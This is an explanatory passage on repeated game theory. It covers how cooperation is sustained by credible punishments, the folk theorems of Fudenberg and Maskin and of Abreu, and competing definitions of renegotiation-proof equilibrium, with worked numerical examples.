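In games of common interest, players can sustain efficient play without threatening punishment. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet and can each go to a café or a station. They get 2 each if both go to the café, 1 each if both go to the station and 0 if they miss each other. Going to the café every day is efficient, and a player who went to the station instead would lose 2 that day, so neither has to threaten the other. They could still get stuck going to the station every day, which is also an equilibrium, but their problem would then be coordination,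 since neither would be tempted to deviate.

Some games with partly conflicting interests do not need threats either. Ali describes a former couple who both prefer Led Zeppelin to Rush but want above all to avoid each other. If they go to different concerts, the one who hears Led Zeppelin gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they go to the same concert, both get 0. They can take turns hearing Led Zeppelin and average about 2 each, which is efficient and fair. The one at Rush has no reason to switch, because joining the ex would mean getting 0 instead of 1. The schedule works even if neither ever reacts to what the other has done, because their choices each evening are an equilibrium of the stage game.

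### Games with a temptation on one side

In other games, only some players can gain by deviating from the efficient outcome, so only they need to be deterred. Carroll uses a standard example in which a firm sells to a new buyer in each round. The buyer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one without seeing the quality first. If the firm provides high quality and the buyer chooses the expensive product, the firm earns 4 and the buyer 2. The firm could instead provide low quality and earn 6, leaving the buyer with −6. The buyer can't gain by switching to the cheap product, which gives a payoff of 0, when the expensive one is high quality and gives 2.

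If later buyers respond to low quality by choosing the cheap product from then on, the firm earns 0 in each of those rounds instead of 4. Its temptation is 2, so it provides high quality when 4 ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Only buyers need to be able to punish. A buyer loses nothing by punishing if the firm has switched to low quality, since the expensive product would then leave the buyer with −6.

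Carroll also shows that such deterrence can work when nobody knows which game will come next. He considers two variants of the example, either of which may come up in any round, and lets the firm sabotage its own products at a loss as a third option. After a deviation, the firm must do so for one round before normal business resumes. In both variants, and at every stage of the plan, the firm can gain at most 3 by deviating and would lose at least 6 in the next round. The plan therefore works whenever 6δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. The players can check this without knowing the firm's continuation payoffs, because only the gap between reward and punishment matters.

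A player who won't play again is harder to deter because future losses don't affect them. Fudenberg and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma between one long-lived player and a series of opponents who each play once. If both sides move at the same time, the one-time opponents always defect, so the long-lived player defects too. If the opponent moves first, cooperation becomes possible because the long-lived player can respond within the same round. The opponent then cooperates to avoid immediate retaliation, and the long-lived player cooperates to keep the trust of future opponents. If the opponent moves second, cooperation fails again because the long-lived player has already acted and can't retaliate.

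## What makes a threat of punishment credible

A player's ability to retaliate deters others only if they think the player might use it. The original folk theorem does not address this problem, because its players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff forever, however much this lowers their own payoffs. In "Destroy the World", Ann can get 6 by deviating from an outcome that gives each player 5, and Bob would have to take −10 in every round to hold her to 0. He gets at least 2 in any round in which he doesn't punish her, so Ann knows that he wouldn't keep punishing her forever.

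Subgame perfection requires that the punisher do at least as well by carrying out the threat as by doing anything else. Bob loses heavily in any round when he punishes Ann, so he has reason to do it only if it improves his payoffs in later rounds.

### Returning to a one-round equilibrium

Friedman avoided the problem by having the players return permanently to a one-round equilibrium, which no player gains by leaving, however impatient they are. But this punishment is sometimes too mild. In Destroy the World, the one-round equilibrium gives Ann her 6 and Bob 2, so returning to it would reward her for deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin mention a similar case with two firms that choose how much to produce. Friedman's theorem does not cover the outcome in which one firm commits to a large output and the other adapts to it, because the smaller firm would be better off in the one-round equilibrium.

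### Punishing those who fail to punish

To use harsher punishments, the players need to give the punishers a reason to carry them out. Aumann and Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, did this by having the players punish anyone who fails to punish. If Ann deviates, Bob holds her to her minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out her gain. If Bob fails to do so, Ann holds him to his minmax payoff for long enough to make him regret it, and if she fails to do that, he punishes her for longer still.

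The chain works when players do not discount the future, but Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player example in which it fails for every δ below 1. The two actions are "mild" and "harsh", and the first number in each cell is again the row player's payoff.

| | Other player is mild | Other player is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Harsh | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Being mild is always better in a single round. A player can hold the other to the minmax payoff of 0 only by being harsh, and the punisher then gets −2.

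Suppose the players aim for an average of 0.5 each. In every round, a public lottery selects mildness for both with probability 3/4 and harshness for both with probability 1/4. Constant mildness would give both players more, but the folk theorem also covers inefficient targets above the minmax payoff, such as this one. A player is tempted to be mild when the lottery selects harshness, because this raises the player's payoff from −1 to 0. With δ = 0.99, the shortest punishments that would deter each offense are as follows.

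| Offense | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|
| Being mild when both should be harsh | 3 |
| Refusing to carry out the 3 rounds | 18 |
| Refusing to carry out the 18 rounds | 187 |
| Refusing to carry out the 187 rounds | No number is enough |

A player who carried out the 187-round punishment would get −2 in each of those rounds and average about −1.6 overall. The same player could average at least 0 by being mild throughout, so no further threat could make the punishment worthwhile. If nobody would carry out the 187 rounds, nobody has to fear them, and the shorter punishments in turn stop being credible.

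Without discounting, each punishment would have to last about five times as long as the one before, and the players could keep lengthening them forever. With discounting, a very long punishment is not much worse than a fairly long one because the distant rounds hardly count. More patient players could add a few more levels of punishment, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that each level requires a δ closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is enough for all of them.

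Real groups also punish people who fail to punish, which is called second-order punishment. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* reports on games where people contributed to a common good and could pay to punish free riders. The option of second-order punishment raised cooperation but lowered efficiency in one version of the game, and made no significant difference to either in another.

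### Punishing together for a fixed time

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for two players replaces the growing chain with a single punishment that both players carry out together. After any deviation, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again.

In the game of mild and harsh actions, one round is enough. After a deviation, both players are harsh for a round and get −1 each, and then they resume the lottery. A player who goes along with this averages

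−(1 − δ) + 0.5δ = 1.5δ − 1.

A player who is mild instead gets 0 in that round and then faces the same punishment in the next. This delay helps the player only if the punishment's average payoff is below 0. Going along is therefore at least as good when 1.5δ − 1 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 2/3. The same threshold is enough to deter the original deviation. At δ = 0.99, the chain of punishments fails at its fourth level, but this plan works because δ is well above 2/3.

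The deviator now also plays harshly, so the punisher gets −1 instead of −2. More importantly, refusing to punish now leads to the same punishment as the original offense, so the players never need a longer one.

The method also makes Bob's threat credible in Destroy the World. Suppose that after any deviation Bob uses his destructive action for one round, while Ann plays the action that gave her 6, and they then go back to 5 each. Ann gets 0 in the punishment round whatever she does, but her prescribed action leaves Bob with only 2 if he spares her. With δ = 0.9, Bob averages 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 by punishing her. If he spares her, he gets 2 now and the punishment is still due in the next round, so he averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.35. He therefore prefers to punish, as he would at any δ above 0.8.

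Fudenberg and Maskin's general proof requires a punishment long enough to outweigh the largest gain a player could make by deviating from the plan, but short enough that going through it and returning to the plan is better than getting the minmax payoff forever. If it were too long, a player would do better to resist in every round. When δ is close to 1, some length always satisfies both conditions.

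Punishments of this kind can also hold players in outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium. Ray discusses an example from a textbook by Osborne in which the only one-round equilibrium gives both players 4, more than any other outcome. The players could still settle on a pattern that pays each of them 2, although either could get 3 by deviating. If anyone deviates, both take the most destructive action for two rounds, for a payoff of 0, and then go back to 2 each. A player who resists the punishment gets at most 1 and restarts the two rounds. Sticking to the punishment is worthwhile when 2δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.71. Ray remarks that a theory meant to explain why people cooperate also explains why they might do worse than if they met only once.

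### Rewarding the punishers

Three or more players may have no way to minmax one another all at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for larger groups therefore has the others punish only the deviator, and compensates them later. Each player has a base payoff slightly below what the original plan gives them. After a deviation, play goes through two phases:

- In the punishment phase, the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, enough to wipe out the gain.
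- In the reward phase, which lasts forever, the deviator gets the base payoff and everyone else gets the base payoff plus a small bonus.

If a player deviates during either the punishment phase or the reward phase, a new punishment phase begins against that player. The player being punished has no reason to deviate, because the prescribed action is already the best reply to the others and deviating only delays the reward phase.

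The bonus can be small because it lasts. Suppose that Cara, a third player, gets −3 in each of the five rounds in which she helps to punish Ann. Her base payoff is 1, her bonus is 0.1, her minmax payoff is 0, and the most she could get in any round is 3. With δ = 0.999, she averages about 1.08 if she punishes. If she refuses, she gets at most 3 in that round, 0 in the next five and 1 from then on, which averages about 1.00. Without the bonus, she would average only 0.98 by punishing, so she would refuse, and in this example she would still refuse if she were more patient. With the bonus, she is willing to punish whenever δ is above about 0.994.

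The reward phase can also solve a problem that arises in some games, where the punishers can hold a player to the minmax payoff only by randomizing, as a goalkeeper must to keep a penalty taker guessing. The other players see which action a punisher took but not whether the punisher chose it at random. If one action gives a punisher a higher payoff, the punisher will be tempted to choose it every time.

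Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by making the reward depend on the actions the punisher took. If one action yields *g* less than another in the current round, its continuation payoff must be higher by exactly ((1 − δ)/δ) × *g*. The punisher is then indifferent between the actions and willing to randomize as the plan requires. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses a reward phase both to give punishers a bonus and to keep them indifferent. The compensation has to be exact, so it depends on δ, which is why players in a Blackwell equilibrium cannot use some of these punishments.

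### Players with the same interests

A reward phase is possible only if the players can raise a punisher's payoff without also raising the deviator's. Full dimensionality of the set of feasible payoffs guarantees that they can. In the three-player game in which everyone gets 1 if all three actions match and 0 otherwise, the players' payoffs are always equal, so a reward phase is impossible. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game gives a player less than 1/4.

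In a single round of that game, two players try to hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. Whatever the third player does will match one of them, so the other punisher could switch and give all three a payoff of 1. To prevent this, the group would have to threaten that punisher with something worse than the current punishment. But all three players always get the same payoff, so if the group were already using the worst equilibrium for the third player, it would have nothing worse to threaten the punisher with.

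Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that the theorem holds even without full dimensionality, as long as no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players have equivalent utilities if they rank all lotteries over outcomes in the same way, so that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's. For example, three players who divide a fixed sum violate full dimensionality, because any two of their payoffs determine the third. But no two of them have equivalent utilities, and they can reward the punishers at the deviator's expense.

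The weaker condition is enough because credible punishment only requires that a player who is supposed to punish someone else expects to do worse by refusing and becoming the next target. The group therefore needs one continuation of the game for each possible deviator, with every player worse off in their own than in anyone else's. Abreu and colleagues prove that such payoffs exist whenever no two players have equivalent utilities and nobody is indifferent among all outcomes.

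The condition that no two players have equivalent utilities is also necessary in games where no two players can receive their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. In other games, the folk theorem can hold even if players have equivalent utilities. For example, Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player theorem covers two players with identical interests, because they can minmax each other at the same time.

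When some players do have equivalent utilities, a folk theorem still holds with a higher minimum. Benoît and Krishna explain that a player will not do anything too damaging to someone with equivalent utility, because it would hurt both equally. They use Quan Wen's effective minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff a group can hold a player to when anyone who shares that player's interests is also free to make the best reply. In the matching game it is 1/4, the minimum that Fudenberg and Maskin found. Wen proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above this minimum.

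### One punishment for each player

All these plans treat a failure to punish like any other offense. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players who discount the future never need a more complicated plan, such as one with a different response to every possible sequence of offenses, at least if they do not randomize. He showed that any path of play that is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium is also possible with what he called a simple strategy profile. With *n* players, this consists of *n* + 1 paths: the intended one, and one punishment for each player. Whenever a player deviates alone from any of these paths, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment.

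The proof begins by showing that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. It then takes any equilibrium and replaces whatever follows a player's deviation with the worst equilibrium for that player. The deviation is no more attractive than before, so the player still has no reason to deviate. The new punishment is credible because it is an equilibrium. The same replacement works for deviations during a punishment, so no other punishments are needed.

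A small offense can therefore lead to the same punishment as a large one. Abreu notes that players who discount the future have no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". The severity of the punishment does not reduce their payoffs, because no offenses occur on the intended path.

To test a simple strategy profile, we need only check that, at each point on each of its paths, no player could gain more by deviating than they would lose by starting their own punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses this test to define when a threat of retaliation can sustain collusion between algorithms.

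A short example in the prisoner's dilemma has three paths, one for cooperation and one for each player's penance. Ann and Bob cooperate in every round unless one of them deviates. The deviator then does one round of penance, cooperating while the other defects, before both return to cooperation. Bob gets −1 in his round of penance and 2 in each later round, an average of 3δ − 1. If he defects instead, he gets 0 and still has to do penance in the next round. He is therefore willing to do it at once when 3δ − 1 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 1/3. The same condition deters the original defection, so penance works at the same threshold as grim trigger. Ann needs no extra incentive to punish Bob, since his penance benefits her.

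In other games the punisher also suffers. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) found that the most severe punishments in which all the competing firms act alike have a simple "stick-and-carrot" form, a harsh phase followed by a return to better times. In his two-firm example, the stick is the round of high output that costs each firm 15, and the carrot is the return to 10 each. With δ = 0.9, a firm that takes part averages 0.1 × (−15) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.5. It could get 0 in the harsh round by producing little, but the firms would then repeat that round, and its average would fall to 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. A chapter on repeated games from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise explains that firms go through with costly price wars because failing to punish would prolong the punishment and delay the reward.

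Ray shows that firms too impatient for this plan can still sustain low output if the deviator and the punisher have different roles. After a deviation, the deviator produces low output forever and earns 0 each round, while the other firm produces high output and earns 7. The deviator can't earn more than 0 against high output, but the punisher could earn 15 in one round by switching to medium output. If it does, the roles reverse and it earns 0 from then on, so it keeps punishing when 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 8/15. Since 0 is the minmax payoff, no punishment could be worse for the deviator.

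Abreu's result depends on players moving at the same time in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, examine repeated games in which players move in turn within a round, so some can react before the round ends. They give two examples of outcomes that players can sustain only if the response depends on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated.

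### Willingness to punish without a taste for it

None of these constructions requires anyone to enjoy punishing. Bob carries out his threat in Destroy the World because he expects sparing Ann to leave him worse off. With δ = 0.9, he would punish her even if his distaste for it were as bad as losing another 15 in that round, on top of the 10 he already loses. But he must be patient enough and have the right expectations. If he believed that Ann would go back to cooperating after he spared her, he would spare her, and his threat would not be credible.

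A group can therefore make credible threats that look self-defeating when taken alone. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that expelling members who defect can sustain cooperation, whether the number of rounds is finite or infinite. This holds even though the remaining members would prefer to keep the group large, so that expulsion hurts those who impose it, which casts doubt on the threat. Expulsion can also enforce inefficient behavior.

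Many people seem to have some taste for punishing. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reviews experiments in which people could pay to reduce the earnings of others who had contributed little to a group. They often did so, even when the people they punished could not immediately observe it or when everyone was randomly assigned to a new group after each round. Punishers in those conditions had little to gain from the future behavior of the people they punished. If others know that a player has this taste, the player's threat can be credible even in a single meeting, where a selfish player would have no reason to carry it out. In a repeated game, a selfish player's threat can be just as credible, but only as long as the player expects to end up worse off by not punishing.

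## Whether the players would renegotiate a punishment away

Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single player would abandon, but players who can talk to each other might abandon a punishment together. Suppose Ann and Bob both use grim trigger and Bob defects. Each can then expect 0 in every later round, and neither gains by cooperating alone, so the threat is credible under subgame perfection. But Bob could propose that they go back to cooperating. Ann has reason to accept, because each of them would then get 2 a round instead of 0.

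If Bob expects her to accept, he gets 3 in the round in which he defects and 2 afterwards, which is better than 2 throughout, so the threat no longer deters him. A milder punishment has the same weakness if it hurts both players. At δ = 0.9, a round of mutual defection followed by cooperation is worth 1.8 to each of them, and both would rather skip it. Farrell and Maskin consider it inconsistent to say that players can sustain cooperation because they would stop cooperating after a deviation. Players who believe they can sustain cooperation will not give it up just because one of them once cheated.

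Ray's lecture notes on renegotiation give an example with two rounds. The players can get 4 each in the first round, but either could get 5 by deviating. In the second round they can play an equilibrium that gives them 3 each or one that gives them 1 each. They plan to play the better one if nobody has deviated and the worse one otherwise, which deters a deviation if 2δ ≥ 1. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the better equilibrium whatever has happened. Both then have a reason to deviate in the first round, and the best they can do there is 3 each instead of 4, followed by 3 each in the second round.

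### Comparing the parts of one agreement

Farrell and Maskin's basic requirement is weak renegotiation-proofness, which a subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies if none of its continuations is worse for every player than another. The idea is that the players already regard every continuation of their agreement as credible, so they will switch from the one they are supposed to follow to any other that is better for all of them.

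Mutual grim trigger fails this test because one of its continuations is worth 2 to each player and another is worth 0. Mutual always-defect passes because all its continuations are worth 0. Repeating any stage-game equilibrium in every period passes for the same reason, so every repeated game whose stage game has an equilibrium has at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, though it may give the players very low payoffs.

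The definition allows some threats, because past behavior can determine which continuation the players follow as long as they disagree about which is better. If both would rather switch to another continuation, past behavior cannot keep them from doing so.

### Punishments that pay the punisher

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 describes the payoffs that two patient players can sustain under this requirement. Take a feasible and individually rational target that gives Ann *v*ₐ and Bob *v*ᵦ. To punish Bob, the players need a pair of actions with two properties:

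- Bob gets less than *v*ᵦ even if he makes his best reply to Ann's action.
- Ann gets at least *v*ₐ if both players take the prescribed actions.

They need a similar pair of actions to punish Ann. If both pairs exist, the target is weakly renegotiation-proof for every δ close enough to 1. If either is missing, the target is not weakly renegotiation-proof at any δ, except possibly in borderline cases where Bob's best reply gives him exactly *v*ᵦ.

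To see why the conditions are enough, suppose Bob deviates. The players punish him for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If he resists, the punishment starts again. Ann earns at least as much during these rounds as she did before, so she has no reason to end the punishment early. As the punishment proceeds, Bob's continuation payoff rises toward *v*ᵦ while Ann's falls toward *v*ₐ or stays the same. The players therefore never both prefer one point in the plan to another.

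The proof that the conditions are necessary starts from the continuation that is worst for Bob or, if several are equally bad for him, the one of those that is best for Ann. Ann must get at least *v*ₐ in this punishment, or both players would want to return to the original plan. She must also get at least *v*ₐ in its first round. If she got less, the rest of the punishment would be better for her than the whole. It could not also be better for Bob, or both would want to skip ahead to it. It would therefore be just as bad for Bob and better for Ann, but the punishment was chosen as the best such continuation for her. Bob's best reply in the first round cannot give him more than the whole punishment does. Otherwise he would gain by deviating, since he would then face nothing worse than the same punishment again.

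Farrell and Maskin's original proof contained an error. Some targets require the players to vary their actions over time, and the schedule must never reach a point where jumping to another point would raise both players' continuation payoffs. Farrell and Maskin assumed that players could always arrange this by randomizing independently. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) presents a game with two actions per player in which their construction fails, and supplies a different construction. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026), the version that Günther published with two coauthors in 2019 adds a small condition for finite games, that at least one of the two punishers must earn strictly more than the target payoff.

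### Penance

In the prisoner's dilemma, penance meets these conditions easily. Bob cooperates for one round while Ann defects, and then both cooperate again. His continuation payoff is 3δ − 1, as calculated earlier. Ann gets 3 in the first round and 2 in every later one, so hers is

3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

This is more than 2 at any δ below 1. If Bob proposes that they forget the matter and cooperate at once, Ann will refuse.

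| Discount factor | Bob's payoff from penance | Ann's payoff from penance | Payoff to each from one round of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Penance and grim trigger have the same threshold, δ = 1/3, so the players need no extra patience to make their cooperation renegotiation-proof.

When Farrell proposed the idea of renegotiation-proofness in 1983, he conjectured that only constant defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that patient players can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the punisher. A reviewer of the version of van Damme's paper published in 1989 called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In *Renegotiation-Proof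 Equilibrium*, a short reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged that the conjecture was mistaken and that mutual cooperation survives at the same discount factors as when renegotiation is ruled out.

Penance is also efficient. Its payoffs lie on the line between (2, 2) and the outcome in which Ann gets 3 and Bob gets −1, and no feasible outcome is better for both players than any point on this line. Ann and Bob therefore couldn't find an agreement they both prefer to penance, even one unrelated to their original plan.

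However, it requires Bob, the wrongdoer, to cooperate in a round in which he knows Ann will defect. He complies at once if he is sure that Ann will keep insisting, since holding out only delays the penance. But holding out hurts Ann too. If she expected him to hold out for one round, insisting at δ = 0.9 would be worth 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 to her, and she would rather pardon him and get 2. The equilibrium works because each player expects the other to follow the rule, so Ann expects Bob to comply immediately.

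The same punishments support the unequal and inefficient outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Ann can still average 2.6 to Bob's 0.2, because she would get 3 in any round in which she punished him. The punishments also support an outcome in which the two cooperate in only one round out of ten. Farrell and Maskin note that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. A player can hold the other to the minmax payoff while earning 3, more than either could get in any individually rational outcome (at most 8/3).

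### Firms that share a market

Punishment is less rewarding in many other games. One is the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce. Farrell and Maskin suppose that production costs nothing and that the market price is 2 minus total output. Together the firms can earn at most 1, by producing 1 in total. Without renegotiation, patient firms could divide this collusive profit in any way that left something for each.

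Suppose the first firm has cheated, and the second punishes it by producing *x* while the first produces nothing. The second firm then earns *x*(2 − *x*), and the first could earn at most (2 − *x*)²/4 by resisting. If *x* is above 1, raising it further makes the punishment harsher but lowers the second firm's profit. At *x* = 4/3, the second firm earns 8/9 and the first could earn at most 1/9. If the agreement gives the second firm 8/9 of the collusive profit, this is the highest output the second firm can use as a punishment, because if it produced more, it would earn less than under the agreement and both firms would prefer to call off the punishment.

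Each firm therefore needs more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. An even split easily meets this condition. To punish a cheat, the innocent firm can produce 1 and take the whole profit for a few rounds, and the cheat could earn at most 1/4 by resisting. If the punishments must also be efficient, the firms can never produce more than 1 in total, so a cheat can always earn at least 1/4, and each firm needs more than 1/4 of the collusive profit.

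In a Bertrand duopoly, the firms choose prices instead, and the one with the lower price serves the whole market. Fixed-price punishments can support only the one-round equilibrium, in which neither firm makes a profit. If the punisher would make a profit at the fixed price, the cheat can charge slightly less and earn nearly as much as the punisher would have. Each firm would then need to earn more than the other under the original agreement, which is impossible.

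The punisher can do better by choosing prices at random, with probabilities that limit the cheat's expected profit to at most π at any price. The punisher then earns π(1 − ln π) if the cheat charges too much to sell anything. When π is about 0.318, the punisher earns about 0.682, and the two amounts add up to the full collusive profit of 1. Each firm must therefore receive more than about 0.318 of this profit, a much stricter limit than in Cournot duopoly.

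Farrell and Maskin's advertising example shows the same effect from the favored firm's side. Two firms can earn a total of 3 a round if one advertises heavily and the other keeps quiet. Either firm can punish a heavy advertiser by running negative advertisements that turn the campaign against it. The punisher then earns 2 and the heavy advertiser gets −2. No agreement that gives a firm more than 2 survives renegotiation, because that firm would earn less by punishing and would prefer to forgive.

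In these markets, renegotiation rules out the most unequal ways of dividing the profit, because a firm with a very small share has little to lose from being punished, and its rival, which already has most of the profit, has little to gain from punishing it.

### A game without a usable punishment

Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. In the only one-round equilibrium, each player randomizes evenly and wins a third of the time, averaging 1/3. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning. Patient players can sustain this if they cannot renegotiate, because 1/2 is more than their minmax payoff of 1/3.

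If the players can renegotiate, they cannot do better than 1/3 each. Suppose Ann punishes Bob by playing stone, paper and scissors with some set of probabilities. Bob can play the action that beats her most likely one, so he can win at least as often as she plays it. Ann can never win more often than that, because only one of her actions beats whatever Bob chooses. Bob can therefore always do at least as well as Ann while she is punishing him.

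By Theorem 1, Bob's payoff in the original agreement must therefore be at least as high as Ann's. By the same argument with the roles reversed, Ann's must be at least as high as Bob's, so their payoffs are equal. Their payoffs are also equal in every continuation. If one continuation gave them less than another, both would want to switch, so all continuations must be worth the same. The players then cannot punish each other and can only repeat the one-round equilibrium.

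The result depends on the exact payoffs. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, note that a slight change to the payoffs restores an efficient equilibrium. They prove that sufficiently patient players have an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in generic two-player games with finitely many actions, meaning all but exceptional cases like this one. The theorem guarantees at least one efficient outcome, but the players may not consider it fair. The punishments that support it may also be inefficient.

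### Advisers and decision-makers

An efficient equilibrium may still exclude the outcome that one player most wants. Kivinen and Kuzmics study a repeated relationship between an expert who knows the facts and a decision-maker who does not, such as a civil servant and a minister with somewhat different aims. The expert can send any message without directly lowering their own payoff, which theorists call cheap talk. Each round brings a new decision, and the facts come out afterwards.

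Without renegotiation, a patient minister can get the best possible result. The civil servant always tells the truth, and the minister uses the information entirely for the minister's own ends. If the civil servant ever lies, the minister ignores all future advice. But ignoring the advice would hurt both of them, so after a lie they would prefer to start again.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that in any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the minister's payoff stays below the best possible one by at least some fixed amount, however patient the players are. They assume that the minister has a different best action for each set of facts and that the civil servant would sometimes prefer one of the others. While punishing the civil servant, the minister must do at least as well as under the original agreement. If that agreement already gives the minister the best possible payoff, the minister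 can match it only by hearing the truth and acting on it with no concession to the civil servant. But the civil servant can gain by lying to a minister who acts like this, so it doesn't work as a punishment.

The solution is a compromise in which the civil servant tells the truth and the minister chooses actions somewhat closer to what the civil servant wants. The minister can then punish the civil servant by conceding less. In a standard version of the model, where the civil servant always prefers higher actions than the minister does, a more biased civil servant leaves the minister worse off. Without renegotiation, the bias would not affect the best payoff a patient minister could get.

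### Cycles before a last round

When the players know which round will be the last, they can work backward from it to find which agreements will survive renegotiation. Ray does this for a lender and a borrower. The borrower can invest in a good project or a bad one, but the lender can dictate the choice. The lender can therefore threaten to require the bad project, and has no reason to negotiate this threat away because both projects earn the lender the same interest.

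Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty worth 110. In the last round the lender can safely lend 100, since the borrower then owes 110. Suppose also that the good project earns the borrower 22 more on each 100 lent than the bad one. In the second-to-last round, the lender can threaten to insist on the bad project in the last round if the borrower defaults. Defaulting would then lose the borrower 132, the penalty of 110 plus the 22, so the lender can safely lend 120. One round earlier, the same threat applies to two later loans, and the safe amount rises to 144.

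If the bad project can use at most 130, insisting on it with three rounds left would mean a smaller loan and less interest. Both sides would prefer the good project, so the lender can no longer threaten to use the bad one in that round. With four rounds left, there is again only one way to continue, and the safe loan falls back to 100. In a game of six rounds, the loans are 144, 120, 100, 144, 120 and 100, so they regularly shrink even though nobody has defaulted.

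Such cycles need not occur in long games. Farrell and Maskin report a result by Benoît and Krishna that as the number of rounds grows, the set of payoffs that survive renegotiation either shrinks to a single point or becomes efficient, and that in generic games it becomes efficient.

### Rival definitions

Under weak renegotiation-proofness, the players compare only the continuations of their current agreement. Two players who always defect therefore pass the test, although both would gain by agreeing to cooperate and to punish any defection with penance. Ray also points out that the players may be able to use a set of weakly renegotiation-proof continuations to support something better in the current round. They would then no longer be content with the original set.

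Farrell and Maskin therefore call a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, when δ is close to 1, this leaves exactly the efficient payoffs along the upper edges of the kite. In their Cournot example, each firm must get more than a quarter of the profit. In Bertrand duopoly, however, patient firms have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin concede that the requirement may be too strict, since it can rule out an agreement because of an alternative that is not credible either.

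Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, who arrived at the weak definition independently, dealt with this problem in another way. Under their definition, a set of agreements can survive even if both players would sometimes prefer to switch to a rival set, as long as they would also sometimes want to switch back, either directly or through a chain of other sets. At least one set always meets this definition. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with moderately patient players, only cyclical behavior does.

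*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce, 1987) allows an agreement to include punishments that hurt everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed to punish any defection with one round of mutual defection, and Bob has just defected. He proposes to skip the punishment this time but keep the rule for the future. Ann can answer that they would have the same reason to skip it next time, so the rule would be worthless. Under Pearce's definition, players do not switch to an agreement they would later want to restart in the same way.

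Grim trigger still fails. After a defection, the players could agree to defect for one more round, then cooperate, and punish any later defection with a single round of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9 this plan is worth 1.8 to each player, compared with 0 under grim trigger's punishment. Neither player's continuation payoff falls below 1.8 under the plan, so they would never want to restart it.

*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) considers symmetric games in which the players have equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low continuation payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement never gives anyone such a low payoff, whatever happens. Under this definition, penance no longer survives renegotiation. At δ = 0.9, Bob's penance leaves him with 1.7. He can object because nobody would ever get less than 1.8 if the punishment were one round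 of mutual defection. Ann prefers penance because it gives her 2.1, but her preference does not defeat his objection.

| Definition | What the players compare a continuation with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Maskin, weak | Other continuations of the same equilibrium | Constant defection passes |
| Farrell and Maskin, strong | All weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria | Some games have no solution |
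| Bernheim and Ray | Rival sets of agreements, unless the current set defeats them in turn | A solution always exists but may involve cycles |
| Pearce | Rival agreements, judged by their worst continuations | Punishments may hurt everyone |
| Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti | The lowest payoff that a rival agreement ever gives anyone | The wrongdoer can object to penance |

These definitions also assume that a new agreement replaces the old one completely. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo and by Geir Asheim in which the original agreement keeps some force as a social norm, so any player can later insist on returning to it. This can make renegotiation dangerous. In Asheim's model, Ann might pretend to accept Bob's proposal to skip his punishment, defect while he cooperates, and then insist on the original norm. She would not be punished under that norm, because neither of them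 was following it when she defected.

No single definition has prevailed, partly because each rests on a different guess about how the players would negotiate. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti wrote in an earlier version of their paper that it is unclear how to model renegotiation without a satisfying theory of bargaining power. Miller and Watson try to address this problem with contractual equilibrium, which models the negotiations explicitly, including what happens when the players fail to agree. Kivinen and Kuzmics find little dispute that an agreement should at least be weakly renegotiation-proof, but no consensus on what else to require. Pearce's definition does not impose even that minimum, because it permits punishments that weak renegotiation-proofness rules out.

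### Fines

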